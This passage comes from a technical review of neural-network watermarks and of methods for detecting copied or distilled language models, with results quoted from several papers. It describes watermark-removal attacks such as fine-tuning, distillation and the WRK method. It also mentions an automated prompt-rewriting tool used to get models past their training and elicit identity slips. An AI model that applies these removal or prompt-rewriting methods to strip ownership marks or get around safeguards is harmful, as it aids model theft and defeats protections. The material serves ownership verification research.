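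All three altered models escaped detection, but only the last would meet the five-point limit on accuracy loss set by Lukas and colleagues. Whether the data-free attack removed the fingerprint or merely damaged the model depends on how much accuracy a thief is willing to lose.

### Certified watermarks

Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* that a thief who moves a watermarked model's weights by less than a stated Euclidean distance, in any direction, can't reduce its accuracy on the trigger set below a stated level.

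The guarantee applies to a smoothed score. The examiner makes many copies of the suspect, adds random noise to every weight, measures each copy's trigger set accuracy and takes the median. Let $h_p(\theta)$ be the accuracy below which a share $p$ of the noisy copies fall when the original weights are $\theta$, so that $h_{50\%}$ is the median. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the thief changes the weights by $\delta$, then

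$$h_{50\%}(\theta+\delta)\ \ge\ h_{\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)}(\theta)\qquad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_2<\epsilon,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations.

Suppose $\sigma=1$ and a thief moves the weights by up to 1. Since $\Phi(-1)$ is about 0.16, the guaranteed median is the 16th percentile of accuracy among the owner's noisy copies. These copies form a cloud around the marked weights, and the thief shifts the whole cloud by up to one standard deviation. In the worst case, all the low-scoring weights lie beyond a flat plane one standard deviation away, and the thief moves the centre of the cloud directly to that plane. Half of the shifted copies still score at least the guaranteed value, so the median can't be lower.

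To make the mark withstand noise, Bansal and colleagues add noise to the weights while training on the trigger pictures. This took twice as much computing time as regular training and lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from 89.3 to 86.0 per cent. They then estimated the guarantee from 10,000 noisy copies. The last column below comes from a separate search for the weight change that does the most damage to ordinary accuracy:

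| Distance moved | Guaranteed trigger accuracy, σ = 1 | Guaranteed trigger accuracy, σ = 1.2 | Test accuracy after the most damaging change found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 80.5% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 100% | 76.2% |
| 1.0 | 51% | 98% | 67.1% |
| 1.2 | 5% | 74% | 56.1% |
| 1.4 | 0% | 24% | 32.0% |
| 1.8 | – | – | 8.4% |

With $\sigma=1$, the owner is guaranteed a trigger set accuracy of at least 51 per cent if the weights have moved by less than 1. More noise extends the guarantee to larger changes, but the network's ordinary accuracy falls to 84.2 per cent. A change of 1.8 in the most damaging direction reduces a ten-class model to guessing, so Bansal and colleagues conclude that certifying a larger radius would be meaningless.

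That conclusion doesn't fit the attacks in the same paper. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step of fine-tuning. In the first epoch (one pass through the data), fine-tuning moved the weights by 2.85 at a low learning rate and by 19.93 at a rate ten times higher. A thief therefore leaves the certified region within the first half of an epoch, and often much sooner. Fine-tuning can move the weights much further than 1.8 without ruining the model because it moves them in directions that preserve accuracy.

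The guarantee covers only loss of the mark, not false positives, so the examiner still has to compute the smoothed score for unmarked models. Smoothing also requires access to the suspected copy's weights.

### How far the weights moved and how much of the mark was left

The same experiments show how poorly distance predicts removal. Besides fine-tuning on correct labels, Bansal and colleagues started from the marked model and trained it further on the original model's answers. They used either its labels alone (hard-label distillation) or its full probabilities (soft-label distillation). They measured the distance from the marked weights, apparently as a running total, and compared an ordinary trigger set mark with their noise-trained one:

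| Attack, CIFAR-10 | Learning rate | Distance after 1 epoch | After 10 epochs | Ordinary mark after 50 epochs | Noise-trained mark, by queries | Noise-trained mark, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.0001 | 2.85 | 8.45 | 17.2% | 9.4% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.001 | 19.93 | 45.73 | 14.1% | 10.9% | 100% |
| Hard-label distillation | 0.001 | 19.40 | 38.04 | 29.7% | 81.3% | 100% |
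| Soft-label distillation | 0.001 | 19.29 | 27.34 | 81.3% | 100% | 100% |

After one epoch at the higher rate, fine-tuning and soft-label distillation had moved the weights almost equally far, by 19.93 and 19.29. But after 50 epochs, one model kept 14 per cent of the ordinary mark and the other kept 81 per cent.

Those distances and scores were measured at different times, and the distances had diverged by the tenth epoch. Among the three attacks at the higher rate, those that had moved the model farther by then left less of the mark. These three rows support Bansal and colleagues' use of distance as a rough guide to an attack's strength.

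Low-rate fine-tuning moved the weights by only 8.45 after ten epochs, less than a third as far as soft-label distillation, but it left 17 per cent of the mark, while distillation left 81 per cent. The attacker's training data appears to matter more than how far the weights move. Soft labels contain much more of the original model's behaviour than correct labels do, which probably helps to preserve the mark.

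The last two columns also give conflicting results. After fine-tuning, an owner who could only query the model would conclude that the noise-trained mark was gone, while an owner who could add noise to the weights would find it intact. The reverse happened when Bansal and colleagues reset the last layer and retrained only that layer: the smoothed score fell to zero within 32 seconds, but the query test still gave a perfect score. Anyone reporting that a mark was removed should therefore name the test that no longer detects it.

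Shuffling the units had erased the DeepSigns watermark, but it had no effect on either score, even though it can move the weights a long way. The smoothed score doesn't depend on the order of the units because random noise of equal strength on every weight has the same distribution after a reordering.

### Unmarked models close to the marked one

A small change to a model's weights may be enough to remove its watermark. *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined models with weights close to those of a watermarked CIFAR-10 network and found many that were accurate but lacked the watermark. Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the watermark at a relative distance of 0.14 from the watermarked network. Changing the weights in the direction that weakened the watermark fastest brought its score close to zero within a relative distance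 of 0.03.

Unrelated layers are usually about 1.41 apart by this measure, so a suspect at 0.03 or 0.14 from the marked model is almost certainly a copy, even though the mark is missing. The mark is easy to remove because removal takes only a small change to the model, which is also why the distance remains strong evidence of where the suspect came from.

To strengthen the mark, Gan and colleagues search for these nearby unmarked models during training and teach them the mark too. If $L_c$ is the training error on ordinary pictures and $L_w$ the error on the trigger pictures, they solve

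$$\min_\theta\Big[L_c(\theta)+\alpha\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\|\theta\|_2}L_w(\theta+\delta)\Big].$$

The inner search finds the weight change that damages the mark most, and the outer search adjusts the weights so that the mark survives that change. On CIFAR-10, the inner search considers changes of up to 2 per cent of the length of the weight vector. An exact inner search is infeasible, so the method approximates it with a single step in the direction that increases the watermark loss $L_w$ fastest.

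This did not work at first. Their networks rescale each layer's activations by the average and spread of the current batch of pictures. The batch contained only trigger pictures during the search, while an attacker would use ordinary ones. The method worked well once they took the averages from ordinary pictures.

These are the shares of trigger pictures that still produced the planted answer after fine-tuning, for three types of trigger on CIFAR-10:

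| Training method | The word "TEST" added | Noise added | Unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.8% | 28.4% | 18.8% |
| With random noise, after Bansal and colleagues | 27.0% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| With the worst-case search | 96.6% | 66.5% | 96.2% |

In Gan and colleagues' experiments, random noise in training weakened the mark, contrary to most of the earlier results on CIFAR-10. They attribute the difference to the small learning rates in the earlier study, but the two studies also used different optimisers, so their learning rates aren't directly comparable. Even with the new method, an attack that reconstructs the trigger and then trains the model to ignore it left only 3.2 per cent of the mark that used added noise.

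### Distance and direction

*Certified Neural Network Watermarks* gives a guarantee that covers changes to the weights in every direction, so it has to assume that the thief knows the worst one. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) presents a watermark for language models whose weights anyone can download, and gets a much stronger result by assuming that the thief doesn't know the direction.

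The last layer of such a model can add a constant, called a bias, to the score of each token. The owner adds a small random number to every bias. If $w^*$ is the list of original biases and $\Delta$ the list of added numbers, the marked biases are $w^*+\Delta$, and $\Delta$ is the secret key. To test a suspect with biases $c$, the owner computes

$$s=(c-w^*)\cdot\Delta.$$

An untouched copy scores $\|\Delta\|^2$, the original scores zero, and an independent set of biases should score near zero. The test is positive if the score exceeds a threshold and the suspect's biases lie within a fixed distance of the marked biases.

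The biases whose score $s$ equals the threshold form a plane perpendicular to the line from the original biases to the marked ones. For example, let there be two biases, originally (0, 0), and let $\Delta$ be (3, 4). The marked model scores 25, and the owner sets the threshold at 12.5. A thief who knows $\Delta$ can reach the plane by subtracting half of it, which moves the biases by only 2.5. Adding (40, −30) instead would move them 20 times as far, but parallel to the plane, so the score would still be 25.

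With many biases, almost every random direction is nearly parallel to the plane. Suppose there are $n=50{,}000$ tokens and each added number has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon$. The mark then has a length of about $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, or $224\varepsilon$. A random move of length $m$ typically changes the score by about $\varepsilon m$, so a thief who moves the biases at random must move them about $25{,}000\,\varepsilon$, more than 100 times the length of the mark, to have a one-in-six chance of halving the score. Christ and colleagues prove that any thief who doesn't know the mark's direction must move the biases by an amount on the order of $\varepsilon n/\sqrt{\log n}$ to remove the mark. A change that large should make the model useless.

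The proof rests on strong assumptions:

- Having seen the marked biases, the thief considers the original ones equally likely to lie in any direction from them.
- The loss of quality is the Euclidean distance from the original biases.
- For detection from text, the thief alters only the biases of the last layer, and the text contains enough different tokens that the model could easily have chosen otherwise.

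The first assumption fails if the original model is public, because the thief can subtract one set of biases from the other. It may also fail if the thief can estimate from the model's output which tokens it favours.

An owner who has only text adds up the secret numbers for each distinct token in it. Text from a marked model contains more tokens with positive numbers than chance would produce. Christ and colleagues tested this on OPT, a family of open language models, with responses of about 300 tokens. When $\varepsilon$ was at least 0.5, they detected the watermark in at least 80 per cent of responses from the marked OPT-1.3B.

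They then attacked the larger OPT-6.7B by adding more random noise to the biases. When the attacker's noise was as strong as the mark, the detection rate stayed above 80 per cent for $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.6. With noise twice as strong and $\varepsilon=1$, at least half of the responses were still detectable, but another language model rated their quality at 0 out of 100, compared with an average of 59.9 for responses from the unmarked model.

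This is a mild test, because the geometry protects specifically against random noise. A thief who trains the model on new text instead moves the weights in directions that depend on the data. The proof also gives little assurance at practical settings. It shows only that the share of missed texts is at most $\exp(-\varepsilon^4T)$, where $T$ is the number of different tokens. With $\varepsilon=0.3$ and 100 different tokens, that is 44 per cent.

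### Marks in language models after further training

In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) tested that scheme and several others under further training. They point out that this scheme favours the same tokens in every context, and that earlier researchers have reverse-engineered such lists. An attacker who did so would learn the direction that the proof assumes is secret.

Their own method, OpenStamp, changes the favoured tokens according to the meaning of the preceding text. It adds a product of three matrices, $GSP$, to the last layer. $P$ rearranges the activations so that sentences with similar meanings are close together, $S$ uses the result to choose among several lists of tokens, and $G$ raises the scores of the tokens on the chosen list. To test a text of $T$ tokens, the owner computes how much more likely it is under the marked model than under the private original:

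$$\mathrm{LLR}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{p_{\text{marked}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{original}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}.$$

When Bakshi and colleagues trained marked versions of Llama 2 7B on about 60 million tokens of web text, every mark faded, OpenStamp's least. They also trained marked models to follow instructions, a common step after release that has nothing to do with removal. These are the shares of texts they then detected at a 1 per cent false positive rate:

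| Mark in Llama 2 7B | News text | Answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 100% | 69.9% |
| Random biases, after Christ and colleagues | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| GaussMark, random noise in some of the weights | 77.5% | 30.1% |
| Distillation from a model with marked output | 95.2% | 9.0% |

An examiner who looked for the distilled watermark only in the model's answers to instructions might conclude that someone had removed it, even though it would still be clearly detectable when the model continued news articles.

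These rates are for single texts, and an examiner can collect many. At a 9 per cent detection rate, a test of 100 answers would flag about nine, compared with one expected by chance. That is strong evidence if the answers are independent and unmarked models have a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The false positive rate needs checking on control models. Bakshi and colleagues note that the typical LLR score of unmarked text varies with its source, so no single p-value is valid for every source. The distilled mark also varied greatly between runs on these answers, and some copies may have shown hardly any trace of it.

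Compressing the weights to eight or four bits had almost no effect on any of the marks. Replacing the whole last layer with random weights would certainly erase OpenStamp, but it doesn't meet the standard for removal because it badly damages the model. Even after Bakshi and colleagues retrained the new layer on 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity was 351.7, up from 15.1.

OpenStamp works only if the original weights stay private, because anyone who has them can undo the change. Llama 2's weights are public, so these experiments use it as a stand-in for a model that its owner has not yet released.

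### Marks in surrogates

An examiner can compare a surrogate with the original only by their outputs, and fidelity reveals little about whether the mark remains. DeepJudge's developers found that three kinds of surrogate had lost a trigger set mark entirely, but some other marks survive extraction. In *Class-feature Watermark*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) used the same attack to build surrogates of two marked CIFAR-10 models. Both surrogates had a fidelity of about 91.5 per cent, but one gave 99.7 per cent of the planted answers and the other gave 43.0 per cent.

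They then studied thieves who extract a model and try to remove any mark it inherited. Their removal attack, WRK, alters ordinary pictures strongly enough to cross decision boundaries and gives them random labels. It then resets the model's last layer and fine-tunes the model on these and a few normal pictures to disturb the regions where trigger pictures probably lie, without finding the trigger. Applied directly to a CIFAR-10 model with an entangled watermark, WRK lowered the share of planted answers by 91 percentage points and accuracy by 0.5 points.

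Xiao and colleagues write that WRK brought every mark below the level of unmarked models. Their own figures show otherwise for two of the four watermarks:

| Watermark | Unmarked model | Marked model | After WRK |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEA-Defender | 1.0% | 96.5% | 7.6% |
| Blend | 1.5% | 100% | 9.8% |

An owner who bases the threshold on unmarked models might still detect both, because a score can fall by 90 points and still be several times that of an unmarked model.

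The class-feature watermark is an alternative that avoids trigger patterns. The owner collects pictures from several unrelated classes, such as 250 pictures from another collection, and trains the model to put them all in one class. Additional training objectives keep these pictures close to one another and make the model's activations for them more like those for ordinary pictures, which helps the watermark survive extraction.

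The examiner checks whether the pictures still form a group, even if their label has changed. In one experiment, WRK reduced the share with the planted label from 100 to 19.6 per cent, but their activations remained tightly clustered. An owner who can only query the suspect instead adds up the shares that receive the planted label and a second label to which many of them moved. These are the totals for CIFAR-10:

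| Model | Test accuracy | Share with either label |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 93.6% | 12.0% |
| Marked | 93.3% | 100% |
| Marked, after WRK | 92.0% | 96.7% |
| Surrogate | 89.3% | 94.0% |
| Surrogate, after WRK | 88.9% | 79.3% |

On another dataset and with a different extraction attack, the share after both steps was 64.7 per cent. That is below the 70.15 per cent minimum stated in the abstract, but far above the 6.7 per cent for an unmarked model.

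An examiner who picks the second label after seeing the answers also raises the scores of models that are not copies, because any model gives some label more often than the others. Xiao and colleagues report that the second label is predictable from the planted one. The examiner should write down the second label in advance, or choose it in the same way for every control model.

### Combining distance with the test for a mark

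A distance counts as small if it is well below the distances between the marked model and comparable controls. Before comparing weights, the examiner should line up the two models' units.

If the distance is small and the mark is absent, someone may have removed it, but the suspect may also come from a version that never had it. An owner who added the mark by fine-tuning has an earlier checkpoint that is also close to the suspect. With the weights of all three models lined up, the examiner can compute

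$$q=\frac{(\theta_{\text{suspect}}-\theta_{\text{unmarked}})\cdot(\theta_{\text{marked}}-\theta_{\text{unmarked}})}{\|\theta_{\text{marked}}-\theta_{\text{unmarked}}\|^2}.$$

The quantity $q$ is the score of Christ and colleagues divided by its value for an untouched copy. It is 0 for the earlier checkpoint and 1 for the marked model. Training unrelated to the mark should move the weights almost perpendicular to the direction between these two models, and so hardly change $q$. A value near 1 suggests that the suspect started from the marked model. A value near 0 could mean that it did not, or that a thief who knew the direction reversed the change. Luan and colleagues' relative test of trigger answers has the same ambiguity.

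| Distance from the marked model | Mark | What the combination supports |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Present | The suspect is very probably a copy with its mark intact, provided that the owner registered the mark beforehand and unmarked controls fail the test. |
| Small | Absent | If the weights are close, the suspect is very probably a copy. The mark may have disappeared through a deliberate attack or ordinary fine-tuning, or the copy may come from an unmarked version. If only the outputs are close, an independent model of similar quality is also possible. |
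| Large | Present | The suspect may be a surrogate that learned the mark from the victim's answers, or a heavily altered copy. The examiner should also rule out a rigged trigger set and a threshold that is too low. |
| Large | Absent | An independent model would look like this, and so would a surrogate that didn't inherit the mark. The combination is not evidence that anyone removed a mark, and it doesn't prove independence. |

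## Detecting language models trained on another model's outputs

A language model trained on a closed model's answers is among the hardest copies to recognise. The surrogate, or student, has its own weights, so tests that compare weights classify it as independent of the victim, or teacher. The teacher's weights are usually private, and many services return text without probabilities, so an outside examiner may have only the two models' answers to compare.

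Two classifiers can be compared by checking whether their labels match, but language models answer in free text. Two models can explain how to cook rice in different words and mean the same thing, and one model may word its explanation differently each time. The developer of a student model also usually starts with a model already trained on web text and trains it further on the teacher's answers, so many of the student's abilities did not come from the teacher.

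### Measures for free text

The simplest measure is word overlap. The examiner lists every run of $n$ words in each answer and divides the number of runs the two answers share by the number that appear in either. "Boil the rice for ten minutes" and "Cook the rice for ten minutes" share four of six two-word runs, an overlap of 0.67. "Simmer it until soft" shares none with either, though it gives much the same advice.

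Embedding similarity compares the meaning of two answers. A separate network turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the examiner computes the cosine between the two lists. Two correct answers to the same question usually score high, regardless of their source.

If the student returns probabilities, the examiner can also measure how well it predicts the teacher's text. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, the loss of a model $M$ is

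$$\ell_M(x,y)=-\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L}\ln p_M(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

A model that gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 has an average loss of 0.92 on them. A model trained on a teacher's answers should have a low loss on that teacher's other answers, but it will also have a low loss on any simple, repetitive text.

The last kind of evidence is an identity slip, in which one company's model introduces itself as another's.

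### Scoring distillation by resemblance

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to use response similarity and slips about a model's identity to measure how heavily the model relies on distillation. To measure similarity, they had another language model compare each model's answers with GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, and score the similarity from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 3.63, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24.

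To check the score, researchers trained a small Qwen model on the evaluation data. On the hardest set of prompts, the model's similarity score rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three. This shows that imitation raises the score, at least on answers the model was trained on. It does not show that a high score comes from imitation.

Their results for reasoning models show how little the score reveals about who taught whom. These are the scores on mathematics problems for two of the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, for R1 itself and for OpenAI's o1, with a dash where there is no comparison:

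| Model | Similarity to DeepSeek-R1 | Similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| R1 student based on Llama 70B | 3.78 | 3.76 |
| R1 student based on Qwen 32B | 3.77 | 3.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 4.68 |
| o1 | – | 4.50 |

The Llama student resembles its real teacher, R1, only slightly more than it resembles o1-preview. R1 resembles o1-preview more than o1 does. If the score measured the degree of distillation, R1 would have learned more from o1-preview than R1's own students learned from R1.

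Lee and colleagues looked for identity slips with an automated tool that repeatedly rewrites prompts to get past a model's training. They started from 50 questions, such as which company developed the model, and counted the answers that contradicted the facts. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 slipped most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao almost never did. Of the cases in which Qwen-Max claimed to be another known model, 32 per cent involved Claude.

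If a model identifies itself as another model, the other model's name was probably in its training data, but the slip doesn't show how the name got there. Lee and colleagues point out that web pages contain a lot of text from other models, and that some models invent names such as "PersonGPT". A lack of slips is equally weak evidence of independence. Microsoft's Phi-4 relies heavily on GPT-generated data, but it mostly said that Microsoft had developed it, alone or with OpenAI.

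Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, cut the rate of slips from 21.1 per cent to zero for Qwen2.5 72B and from 28.8 to 8.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. Lee and colleagues conclude that base models show more distillation than tuned ones. But a tuned model is the base model with more training, so it has learned from at least as much of the teacher's text, and its lower rate of slips doesn't mean it was distilled less.

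### Picking the teacher from a list

An examiner with a list of possible teachers can try to identify which one's outputs were used to train a student model. In *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025), the candidates were two Llama 3 models, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers used each candidate's outputs to train copies of GPT-2, a much smaller model, to summarise texts, answer questions or follow instructions.

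Wadhwa and colleagues found that the similarity between a student's text and each candidate teacher's text hardly helped to identify the true teacher. The average AUC was about 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. In one question-answering test, a student of Llama 3 8B had a word similarity of 0.54 with its teacher and 0.56 with both Llama 3 70B and Mixtral. How well each teacher predicted the student's text was also an unreliable guide. Gemma predicted its own student's summaries much less well than those of other students.

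Grammatical patterns worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old house stood" and "a simple method works" both become determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They took the 50 most common patterns of four words, trained a simple classifier to recognise the teachers by them, and then ran it on the students' answers. They also trained classifiers on runs of one to four words and on BERT, a small language model that reads the whole text. With five candidates, guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time:

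| Task | BERT | Runs of words | Grammatical patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 46% | 58% | 60% |
| Summaries of medical papers | 55% | 68% | 71% |
| Summaries of film reviews | 40% | 44% | 54% |
| CommonsenseQA questions | 44% | 56% | 69% |
| OpenBookQA questions | 38% | 48% | 51% |
| QuaRel questions | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| Following instructions | 51% | 56% | 55% |

Runs of words also identified the teacher far better than chance, so grammar isn't the whole explanation. A classifier learns which habits distinguish one teacher from the rest and can ignore habits they all share, whereas an overall similarity score also counts what all five teachers would write.

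The classifier always selects one of the five candidate teachers, even if the student learned from none of them. An examiner can therefore use it to choose between suspected teachers but not to establish that distillation took place.

### Subtracting an earlier checkpoint

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, add a second model to the comparison. This reference checkpoint is an earlier version of the student, ideally from just before the suspected distillation. The examiner submits the same prompts to every candidate teacher and measures the loss on each answer under the student $S$ and under the reference $R$. The score for teacher $T_k$ on prompt $x_i$, with answer $y_i^{(k)}$, is

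$$f_{k,i}=-\big(\ell_S(x_i,y_i^{(k)})-\ell_R(x_i,y_i^{(k)})\big)=\ell_R(x_i,y_i^{(k)})-\ell_S(x_i,y_i^{(k)}).$$

A positive score means that the student predicts the teacher's answer better than its earlier version did. The examiner averages the scores over all prompts and names the teacher with the highest average. Here is an example with invented losses:

| Candidate teacher | Loss under the reference | Loss under the student | Score |
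|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 1.60 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| C | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.08 |

The method identifies B as the teacher because the student improved most on B's text after the suspected training. The student's loss is lowest on A's text, but that text was already easy to predict beforehand, and the student has barely improved on it.

Rawat and colleagues tested the score on students whose teachers they knew. They trained four small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B or GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Using two sets of mathematics and reasoning prompts, they produced 24 students and kept the 19 that improved at mathematics after training. For each student, the method had to pick the teacher from four candidates, including a Gemma model that was not one of the teachers, using prompts from the set that the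 student had not seen.

| Method | Students of Llama 3.3 70B | Students of Qwen3 8B | Students of GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Likelihood under the student alone | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Likelihood adjusted for text complexity | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Likelihood relative to the reference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The simple measures did worse than guessing on some teachers because they consistently favour certain kinds of text. A method that always named Llama as the student's teacher would produce exactly the results in the third row. If the evaluation had included only Llama's students, embedding similarity would have looked perfect.

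Subtracting a baseline didn't make every measure reliable. When Rawat and colleagues tried it with embedding similarity, accuracy rose to 67 per cent on Qwen3's students but stayed at zero on GPT-OSS's. Embeddings probably discard too much of the detailed wording that reveals a teacher's habits.

The signal appears early in training. For one small Qwen student, the method could identify each of the three teachers after 32 training examples. It could also use programming prompts to identify the teachers of students trained on mathematics. It was less reliable when the developer had told Llama to answer in a special format that the examiner didn't know about, and identified the right teacher for only two of four students. Showing the candidate teachers a few of the student's answers as examples raised this to three.

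The method can fail if the reference model is unsuitable. For students made by training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on GPT-OSS's answers, accuracy was 100 per cent when the reference was Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or the older Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but zero when it was the base version of either model. With a base model as the reference, the difference also includes the effects of instruction tuning, which apparently hid what the student had learned from GPT-OSS.

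Rawat and colleagues also tested seven public models trained on R1's outputs. Using the score, they identified R1 among ten candidates every time, without knowing the original prompts. But accuracy fell to zero when they scored only R1's final answers and not its reasoning. Many commercial services show users only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it, which seriously limits the test for the owners most likely to need it.

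### The margin test

As with the classifier, some candidate must always come first. Rawat and colleagues therefore look at the margin $\delta$, the gap between the best and second-best average scores. In the invented example it is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. They choose a threshold $\tau$ from students with known teachers and test whether the margin exceeds it by more than chance:

$$t=\frac{\delta-\tau}{s_d/\sqrt N}.$$

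Here $N$ is the number of prompts and $s_d$ is the standard deviation, over prompts, of the gap between the two candidates. With 200 prompts, a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold $\tau$ of 0.067, the example gives $t=4.7$, which is far beyond chance. They test against $\tau$ rather than zero because with 200 prompts a negligible margin can be statistically significant, even for a model that wasn't distilled. If the gaps don't follow a bell curve, they use a rank-based test instead. They also correct for having picked the best of several candidates. A positive verdict requires significant results for the same teacher on two sets of prompts.

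They checked for false detections by removing the true teacher from the list. The threshold came either from other students, with all three teachers represented, or from students of the other two teachers only:

| True teacher | Students detected | Wrong teacher named, familiar teacher | Wrong teacher named, new teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
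| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The test missed six of Llama's seven students, although the score had ranked Llama first for all seven. Llama, which doesn't write out long reasoning, left a fainter trace than the other two teachers. The margin varies so much between teachers that a threshold set on some can be badly wrong for another. A single threshold chosen on the 19 students gave the right answer in 85.5 per cent of cases for those students, but in only 53.6 per cent for the seven public models.

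All the models in these false-positive checks had learned from some teacher. The checks therefore measure how often the test identifies the wrong teacher, but not how often it would flag a model that wasn't distilled from any. The p-values, some below $10^{-20}$, don't measure that either, because they account only for variation in the choice of prompts.

### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues then applied the score to three cases in which outsiders don't know whether distillation took place. The clearest result concerns QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. When the preview version of QwQ-32B was the reference, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first on both sets of prompts, well ahead of the next candidate. The release dates are also consistent with distillation from R1, which came out in January 2025, after the preview in November 2024 and before QwQ-32B in March 2025.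 Rawat and colleagues conclude that QwQ-32B's developers may have trained it on R1's outputs.

Training a model to reason at greater length might also bring it closer to R1's style, even without R1's outputs. A reasoning model whose makers certainly didn't use those outputs would be a good control.

For DeepSeek-R1, Rawat and colleagues used DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and older model, as the reference. OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top, which again raises the possibility of distillation or some other influence. GPT-OSS has no earlier version that would make a good reference, so they used GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had released years before. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest. They call this result highly uncertain, partly because R1 and QwQ may have learned from o1. The o1 service also hides the model's full reasoning, which lowers o1's score.

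A second test relies on the unusually many special characters, such as typographic bullets, in the outputs of o1 and its successor o3. The examiner replaces each special character in o1's answers with a plain-text code and measures how much the student's loss rises, relative to the reference's. The rise was 0.057 to 0.073 for four students that Rawat and colleagues trained on o1's outputs, and at most 0.037 for nine controls. It was 0.937 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.32 to 0.83 for the GPT-OSS models.

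These figures are harder to interpret because they are far above those of the known students. They may reflect heavier training on o1's text, but a poorly matched reference or a model's own tendency to use special characters could also inflate them. Rawat and colleagues treat the test as a cue, not as sufficient evidence on its own. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research, so an independent replication of the findings about OpenAI's competitors would be valuable.

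The method assumes that the student had one teacher and learned from it in the last stage of training. It requires token probabilities from the student and the reference, but only text from the teachers. If one model wrote the training data and another rewrote it, nobody yet knows which one the method would identify as the teacher.

### Telling student from teacher

Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, measures how closely a student imitates its teacher by whether a discriminator, a model trained for the purpose, can tell the two apart. The discriminator sees a prompt and an answer and guesses whether the teacher or the student wrote it. Its advantage is

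$$\mathrm{Adv}=\big|\text{accuracy}-\tfrac12\big|,$$

so guessing scores 0 and a perfect discriminator scores 0.5. A student counts as indistinguishable, up to a limit $\varepsilon$, if no discriminator of a stated type exceeds that advantage on a stated range of prompts within a fixed budget of queries and computation.

Hasan trained a small Qwen model and a small Llama model on 4,000 answers from larger models of the same families. The prompts covered ten areas, from coding to conflicting instructions, with another 1,000 held back for testing. The two discriminators were built on the small language models DistilBERT and RoBERTa:

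| Student | Embedding similarity to the teacher | DistilBERT accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before distillation | 0.788 | 77.8% | 58.4% |
| Qwen, after | 0.862 | 59.8% | 55.3% |
| Llama, before distillation | 0.814 | 64.9% | 65.7% |
| Llama, after | 0.874 | 54.5% | 49.9% |

Distillation made the students harder to identify, but discriminators could still tell them from their teachers slightly more often than chance. The exception was RoBERTa, which did no better than chance on the Llama student. DistilBERT identified that student's answers slightly better than chance, so one discriminator's failure doesn't establish that the models are indistinguishable.

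In a third test, a Llama model was given two answers to the same prompt and had to identify which came from the Qwen teacher. Hasan counted only the cases in which it picked the same answer in both orders. Its accuracy fell from 65.8 to 58.1 per cent after distillation, which roughly halved its advantage over chance, from 0.158 to 0.081. The remaining differences were clearest in formatting, technical subjects, coding and prompts with typos or other noise.

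An examiner can combine many answers, as with watermarked texts. If a discriminator is right 59.8 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote of its verdicts on 101 answers from one model will be correct about 98 per cent of the time.

The Qwen student already had a similarity of 0.788 before training, so the final 0.862 alone doesn't show how much came from distillation. The rise of 0.074 is more informative because it compares the same model before and after. But the study has no student trained on a different teacher, so it can't show how much of the rise comes from learning this teacher's habits in particular.

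### Choosing the baseline

In these experiments, the change from a suitable baseline is better evidence of how a student was trained than the student's distance from the teacher. But an examiner may not have an earlier checkpoint, and the developer may have trained the student further since the distillation.

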